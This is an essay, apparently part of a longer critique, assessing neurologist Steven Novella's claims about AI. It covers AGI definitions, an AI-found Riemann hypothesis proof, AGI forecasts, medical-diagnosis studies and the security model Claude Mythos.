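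They answer the usual objections similarly. Current models seldom act until asked, but the Oracle of Delphi also spoke only when consulted. The models have no bodies, but people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. To have a model of the world, they argue, a system only needs to be able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin answered them with an old thought experiment. A look-up table with a stored reply to every possible input could pass any typed test, but the only intelligence involved would be that of the people who wrote it. So output cannot define intelligence. Maudlin adds that when a person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer, and taking this into account is ordinary good reasoning.

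This defeats a purely behavioural definition of intelligence, including Kazemi's if it is meant as a definition. It is a weaker objection to using behaviour as evidence of intelligence. People can fill a table only with answers they already have, so a table can't plausibly explain how a machine correctly solves a problem that nobody had solved.

Other readers at Daily Nous found gaps in the commentary. Daniel Story pointed out that it defines AGI by what humans can do, but calls it "anthropocentric bias" to include human tasks that need a body. Will Conner thought general intelligence might require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively, and complained that the comparison with the Oracle barely addressed this. Both criticisms seem right, and both concern which abilities a system needs to count as "general".

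### Brittleness

Novella's remaining objection is that LLMs are brittle. He writes that it's not hard to throw one off its game, and he blames this on its lack of true understanding. He gives no example, but Columbia Engineering mentions a model from the GPT-4 period that passed standardized tests yet had trouble identifying the third letter of a word. Failures like this tend to disappear in newer models, so anyone who relies on brittleness as evidence has to keep looking for new examples.

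People fail in odd ways too. Chen and his co-authors point to false memories, cognitive biases and illusions, which people often report with full confidence. A commenter at Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which topics they know less about, while an LLM gives no warning of its errors. If so, anyone who wants to rely on an LLM's answers would have to check all of them.

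The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell acknowledges both AI's failures and its successes. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she credits AI systems with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with helping to solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. She still holds that AI doesn't think or reason as humans do. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she discusses better ways to measure machine cognition. "Jagged" is a better word than "brittle" for a system that does expert work on one task and fails at an easier one.

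### Revising the terms

Novella concluded that LLMs had not achieved AGI and called them a "multi-purpose ANI". He added that he could be wrong, and that AGI might be very close.

The label is strange, since programmers began to speak of AGI to distinguish it from systems that do one thing. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison quoted in January 2026, drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Sloan argued that developers trained AlphaGo and its predecessors each for a particular purpose, whereas language models turned out to be general, so AGI is here. Sloan and Novella could agree about every task a model can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI, because Novella also requires a certain kind of thinking behind the performance.

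He saw the terminology as part of the problem. He wrote that medical experts sometimes meet to revise diagnostic definitions and create new diagnoses as knowledge improves, and that AI may need the same. He gave no example, but multiple sclerosis is a good one from his own field. Doctors once generally needed evidence of two separate attacks to make a definite diagnosis. In 2001 an international panel published criteria that let them use MRI scans as evidence of further disease activity after a single attack.

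Novella suggested that experts could either reserve "AGI" for a system that can "truly derive new knowledge from a general understanding of the world" or downgrade the term to cover current LLMs and invent another for human-level thinking.

The medical comparison is limited because doctors can test a new definition of a disease by following patients to see whether it predicts who gets worse and who responds to treatment. There is no comparable test for a new definition of AGI, and the companies have a financial stake in where the boundary falls. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* treats the *Nature* commentary's use of "AGI" as a choice of category, and warns that words such as "knowing" lead people to infer too much. It argues that an LLM that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but not in the ways that matter to legal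 practice, such as valuing truth.

Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, coined "AjoGI" for jagged, expert-level competence across many cognitive tasks, judged by what a system does rather than what it "is". That is close to the intermediate category Novella asked for. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) calls AGI a term of hype and proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" to replace the Turing test. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* commentary, argues that the question itself is flawed because human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. Rating each ability separately would fit that view better than any single new term.

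### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Novella's stricter standard can at least be compared with what AI has done since. The best case to try is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable numbers *s* is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to almost all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that wherever the function equals zero and the real part of *s* lies between 0 and 1, that real part is exactly 1/2. If this is true, it would tightly limit how irregular the prime numbers can be, because the number of primes up to *x* would differ from a standard smooth estimate by at most a constant times √x log x.

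Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude on November 20, 2026. According to an account quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

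The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) reports that Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a 76,000-line version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

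The result meets the first half of Novella's standard, new knowledge, because no proof existed for Claude to retrieve or imitate. Claude had learned from human mathematics, but so had Alpöge and everyone else who ever proved a hard theorem. Lean's check removes the usual worry that the output is fluent nonsense.

It does not show how to divide the credit. A sceptic could say that a person and a machine produced the new knowledge together, and for this proof that is true. That is harder to argue for the year's other results. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Roughly 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his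 unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis by djbinder (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Counterexamples, which a machine might find by brute-force search, made up a smaller share of AI's results than of people's.

The proof doesn't establish whether Claude meets the second half of the standard, "a general understanding of the world". It shows a very deep command of mathematics, under any definition not designed to exclude machines, but a system could prove theorems about prime numbers while knowing nothing about kitchens or elections.

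The standard is also stricter for machines than for people. Most people never derive any knowledge that is new to humanity, and nobody doubts their general intelligence for that. Duraisamy similarly argues that physicists don't need a Nobel-winning discovery to count as intelligent. If Novella meant new knowledge in a more ordinary sense, such as working out why an unfamiliar machine has stopped, then a famous proof is the wrong kind of evidence and everyday problems would be a better test.

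Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a system can make any number of attempts at a proof and Lean will reject every bad one. No such checker exists for deciding which question is worth researching or whether a company should enter a new market. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

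The chasm they describe improves on Novella's objection that AI is brittle, because it indicates where to look for the failures. It also gives a reason not to jump from an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis to AGI, since all proofs lie on one side of the chasm. But the gap would widen even if AI were improving steadily at open-ended work, as long as it was improving faster at mathematics.

### Forecasts

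Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. *"It's Soon"* (Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported the expectations of Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reported those of Legg, another co-founder. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events.

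| Forecaster | What they are forecasting | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years of October 2026 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive things people typically can | More than 50% likely before 2028; provisionally 65% |
| Institute's experts | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median) |
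| Institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047 (median) |

Legg's milestone is typical human ability, while the institute's is better than near-top professional ability in *every* such occupation, so a single profession where AI lags could delay it for years. This difference matters a lot when AI's abilities are as uneven as they are today. The panel's median dates also assume that the milestone comes this century, and would be even later without that assumption. On the other hand, the institute polled its panel in April and May, before most of the year's famous proofs. Hassabis and Legg gave their forecasts later, when at least some of those proofs were out, but they also work for a company that sells AI.

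Hassabis has proposed a test very close to Novella's standard. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Unlike a proof about primes, the derivation would be new knowledge about the physical world. The test would also be severe, since Einstein is the only person known to have done this.

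Novella has moved towards taking AI more seriously, but he has not revisited his verdict on AGI in his known posts. In May 2025 he still classed LLMs as narrow AI. Two months later, in NeuroLogica Blog's *The Real Risk of AI* (2025), he took a position between seeing AI as hype and seeing it as a miracle, and wrote that the technology had "clearly turned a corner". In NeuroLogica Blog's *AI May Disrupt The Internet* (2026), prompted partly by Claude Mythos, he called the recent advances disruptive but did not discuss whether they amounted to AGI. His 2024 reply gave no date for AGI and allowed that it might be very near, so even Legg's forecast does not contradict it.

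## Advances he accepts: medicine, research and finding software flaws

Novella doubts that general AI has arrived, but he readily accepts some large claims about particular uses of AI. He expects homeopaths to support their claims with sound tests, so it is fair to ask what evidence he had for the AI claims he welcomed.

### Medicine

Novella made his boldest medical claim in his May 2025 NeuroLogica Blog post on AI's hype and substance. He wrote, without naming a study, that AI had "already proven to be equal to or superior to human clinicians" at reading scans, making diagnoses and finding potential interactions, and that this was mostly with general chatbots like ChatGPT.

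For scans, the best evidence at the time came from specialised software rather than chatbots. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their breast scans read either by radiologists using an AI system or by the usual two radiologists without it. The radiologists using AI detected 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. This strongly supports using AI to assist radiologists, but it doesn't show that AI alone beats them, because they still made the decisions.

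General chatbots had less consistent results. *Diagnostic performances of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Pro* reports their scores on 324 cases from "Diagnosis Please", a quiz for radiologists. The chatbots received written descriptions of the images, so a person had already read the scans. Claude 3 Opus got 54% right, GPT-4o 41% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 34%. Yet in *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models*, GPT-4o's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 45 of 48 invented cases. A claim that chatbots match doctors at diagnosis therefore means little unless it specifies the cases.

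Novella was much more demanding on April 15, 2026, when he posted *New Study on AI Clinical Decision-Making* on Science-Based Medicine. He wrote that LLMs were "not even close" to being ready to practise medicine and put them "barely" at the level of competence. Doctors reach that level at about the end of their internship, when they know what to do in perhaps 95% of cases. He thought LLMs could still help experts by filling gaps in their knowledge and suggesting things they had missed. He didn't mention his earlier claim. The two claims are compatible if the earlier one was about single tasks and the later one about managing a patient from start to finish, but then "proven" needed that qualification in 2025.

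This time he discussed *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 models on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. At each stage of a case, the models answered questions about the differential diagnosis (which conditions might explain the symptoms), which tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment, plus some miscellaneous questions. Medical students marked the answers. Every model failed more than 80% of the questions on differential diagnosis but fewer than 40% of those on the final diagnosis.

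Novella quoted the overall scores, which ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, and commented that this was not good enough to practise medicine. But the scores are not percentages of correct answers. Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on the five kinds of question as a five-sided shape, then divided its area by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies are a₁ to a₅, in order around the shape, the score is:

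score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

A model that is 88% accurate on every kind of question scores only 0.77. Novella left out the models' ordinary accuracy, which was between 81% and 90%. The 80% failure rate also sounds worse than it is, because a model failed a question if it missed one of several correct conditions or included a wrong one.

The researchers left the models' optional reasoning settings off, which probably held back the newer ones, but the cases are publicly available, so some models may have seen them in training. No doctors took the test, and Rao and colleagues warn that they did not design it to compare models with people. Novella's comparison with interns is therefore his own estimate, informed by 30 years of teaching medicine.

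He was more persuasive about what written cases leave out. The writer of a case has already gathered the important facts and probably shaped the case knowing how it ended, so students receive it "tied in a bow". Novella suspected that LLMs would do far worse with the noisy and incomplete information of a real clinic. This limitation is a good reason for caution about his 2025 claim too.

Two weeks later, a study in *Science* partly tested his suspicion. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of patients already treated in an emergency department, along with more conventional test cases. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case it correctly identified a patient's history of lupus as the likely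 explanation for the symptoms. Real records are messier than teaching cases, so the result counts against Novella's prediction.

The study doesn't settle the matter, though. You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* points out that the emergency comparison rested on two physicians, neither of them an emergency doctor. The model also worked from text alone, after someone else had examined the patient and written the notes. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said it works "in the real world", as quoted in Slashdot's *In Real-World Test, an AI Model Did Better Than ER Doctors*, which is a bit strong for a test on past cases. The team itself called for prospective trials in real care, according to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026).

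Patients may also struggle to get useful answers from a chatbot by themselves. 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026) describes an Oxford trial in which 1,298 people in the UK worked through medical scenarios using either an assigned chatbot or a source of their choice. The chatbots identified relevant conditions in about 95% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, partly because they gave the chatbots incomplete information. They did no better than the people who chose their own source. The models were old by the time the trial appeared, but newer models also depend on users to describe their symptoms. The result supports Novella's warning that a public chatbot is no substitute for sound medical advice.

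Novella's remedy is always to keep a clinician in the loop. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), epocrates' summary of a JAMA article, warns that supervision may sometimes lower accuracy because clinicians can misjudge when to trust a model. Novella worried about the opposite mistake. He guessed that mediocre doctors would rubber-stamp AI's answers while the best ones used it to improve. A hospital would have to guard against both mistakes, and it may still want a doctor in charge for accountability.

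### Research

Novella cited as evidence that AI speeds up science the "steady stream" of press releases he reads, in which researchers do months of work in hours. He made much the same claim in July 2025 without naming a source.

Universities and journals issue press releases to attract attention, so they don't issue them when AI made no difference. An increase in press releases about AI could mean that it is speeding up research, or only that more researchers use it and press officers know that reporters like it. Saving time on one step may also do little to shorten the whole project. If analysis takes four months of a two-year study, doing it in an afternoon shortens the study by about a sixth. Novella's conclusion may well be right, but the AI proofs in mathematics of 2026 are much better evidence for it than press releases, at least in one field.

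In June 2023, Novella examined one such result more closely in *Using AI for Neuroforecasting* on NeuroLogica Blog. Neuroforecasting means predicting what large numbers of people will like from the bodily responses of a few. In *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning* (2023), Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak played 24 songs to 33 people wearing heart sensors. A streaming service had classed 13 of the songs as hits and 11 as flops. A commercial system converted the heart data into a measure of "immersion", used as an indicator of brain activity. Zak is affiliated with the company that makes the system, though the paper declares no commercial conflict of interest.

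A conventional statistical model classified about 70% of the songs correctly, or roughly 17 of the 24. Calling every song a hit would have got 13 right. Because 24 songs are far too few for machine learning, the researchers generated 10,000 artificial data records resembling the real ones. A program trained on half of these classified 97% of the other half correctly.

That figure is worthless as an estimate of how well the program would do with new songs. Almost all of the program's predictions came from a method that classifies each record by finding the most similar ones in its training data. With 10,000 records generated from 24 songs, it would nearly always find a close match. This error is called data leakage, in which information from the test gets into the training. When researchers at Princeton University corrected it and tested the models on the original data, accuracy was little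 better than random.

On the day the paper appeared, Novella told readers that the data were synthetic and that the researchers still needed to see whether the method could predict hits in the real world. That same day, Pirchner (2023) advertised "close-to-perfect accuracy" in the publisher's press release, *Machine learning helps researchers identify hit songs with 97% accuracy*. But Novella still called the study a "proof of concept", meaning that the approach could work in theory, and a test with leaked answers can't show even that. He then assumed for the sake of argument that the 97% would hold up, and spent most of the post on what such accurate predictions might do to marketing and culture.

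Although he is a neurologist and was unusually well placed to object, he also described the method as using brain activity and never mentioned that the sensors recorded the heart.

### Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software first. Nine days later, Novella wrote on NeuroLogica Blog that Mythos was "really good" at finding flaws. He hoped the outcome would be like that of Y2K, when people prevented a disaster.

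He was right about the main point but careless with the details. He called Mythos "an AI coding app", whereas Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a general-purpose model whose security skills result from its ability to code and reason. This matters because any company that builds a better general model may also end up with a better hacking tool, even if it didn't intend to. Novella also wrote that 40 software companies had access. Anthropic named 11 outside partners, including a bank and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. The New York Times' *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview* also refers to "roughly 40 technology companies", so he may have taken the number from press coverage.

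Novella's most serious mistake was saying that Anthropic estimated its lead at 12 to 18 months. The announcement contains no such estimate. War on the Rocks gives Anthropic's figure as six to 18 months, and the article Novella linked to, Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, put OpenAI about six months behind.

Even six months was too long an estimate of Mythos Preview's lead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 was also generally available,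 as Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted. Anyone relying on Novella's figure would have expected at least a year to prepare, but the head start was about a month.

The institute's simulation had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. The evidence that Mythos finds real flaws is firmer. Anthropic reported in May that reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated as serious. They confirmed about 91% as real and 62% as serious. These figures are more informative than a list of impressive discoveries because they show how often Mythos was wrong.

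Novella usually considers mundane explanations, including a publicity motive, but his post did not mention publicity. The security researcher Bruce Schneier raised it in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, arguing that many smaller models were just as capable. The quick arrival of GPT-5.5 partly supports him. However, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend, so it was a real advance. If many models can find serious flaws, the danger Novella described is greater, because no company can contain it by withholding its own model.

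Novella's hope that this will end as Y2K did depends on fixing the flaws, which is much slower than finding them. Anthropic estimated that by late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75.

Mythos did not change Novella's general view of LLMs. In *Richard Dawkins Discovers AI and Philosophy*, published on NeuroLogica Blog on May 7, 2026, he wrote that chatbots were improving quickly but remained "fragile". When he asked ChatGPT whether to walk or drive to a carwash 100 metres away, it told him to walk. When he reworded the question, it pointed out that he would need to bring the car. He deserves credit for trying this himself, but he reports only one answer to each wording, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another try.

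Novella advised anyone who wants to expose the fragility of LLMs to "get technical and specific". Mythos fits that advice poorly, since finding flaws in code is highly technical and specific work. He also described LLMs as "completely derivative", reflecting what is already out there. But Mythos had found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Novella had accepted in April that it found flaws nobody had noticed for years. The carwash answer is a real failure too, but Melanie Mitchell's word "jagged" describes this mix of success and failure better than "fragile" does.

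### Flawed tools, deployed too fast

In *The Real Risk of AI*, published on NeuroLogica Blog in July 2025, Novella wrote that the main danger is how companies introduce AI. He doesn't mind companies breaking things while developing a product, but he objects to their doing it in public. In his view, AI can be a well-integrated tool for experts, or a poor one that "functionally replaces experts". He wants companies to stress-test a system and train staff before deploying it, and to let technicians see what it is doing and override it.

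His main example is his attempt to move a work phone number to his personal account. It should have taken 20 minutes but took 10 days, and the phone company's representatives spent some of that time fixing problems that other representatives had caused. Insiders later told him that the likely reason was a new AI system, which the company had introduced too quickly and optimised for selling more products. The representatives did not know how to use it well or what its error codes meant.

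This explains what he fears, but it is weak evidence that AI causes it. He had one bad experience and a second-hand explanation that he called only "likely", yet two paragraphs later he wrote that "AI is now in charge". Phone companies provided terrible service long before they had AI, and an ordinary new computer system with badly trained staff could have produced the same 10 days. By his own Bayesian method, the experience is not much more likely if AI was to blame than if it wasn't. He was too quick to accept a claim against AI here, so his lapses do not all favour it.

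Another example in the post has much clearer evidence of AI use. A report from Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s health commission cited studies that do not exist, and Novella thought it overwhelmingly likely that someone had used AI and nobody had checked the references. LLMs are known for inventing perfectly formatted references, and people who write their own reports seldom do that.

In 2025, Novella could not have known how Mythos's scans would affect open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already receiving large numbers of poor bug reports written by AI. Anthropic and outside security firms checked many of the flaws before reporting them, and sent others unchecked when maintainers requested it. Some maintainers still asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.
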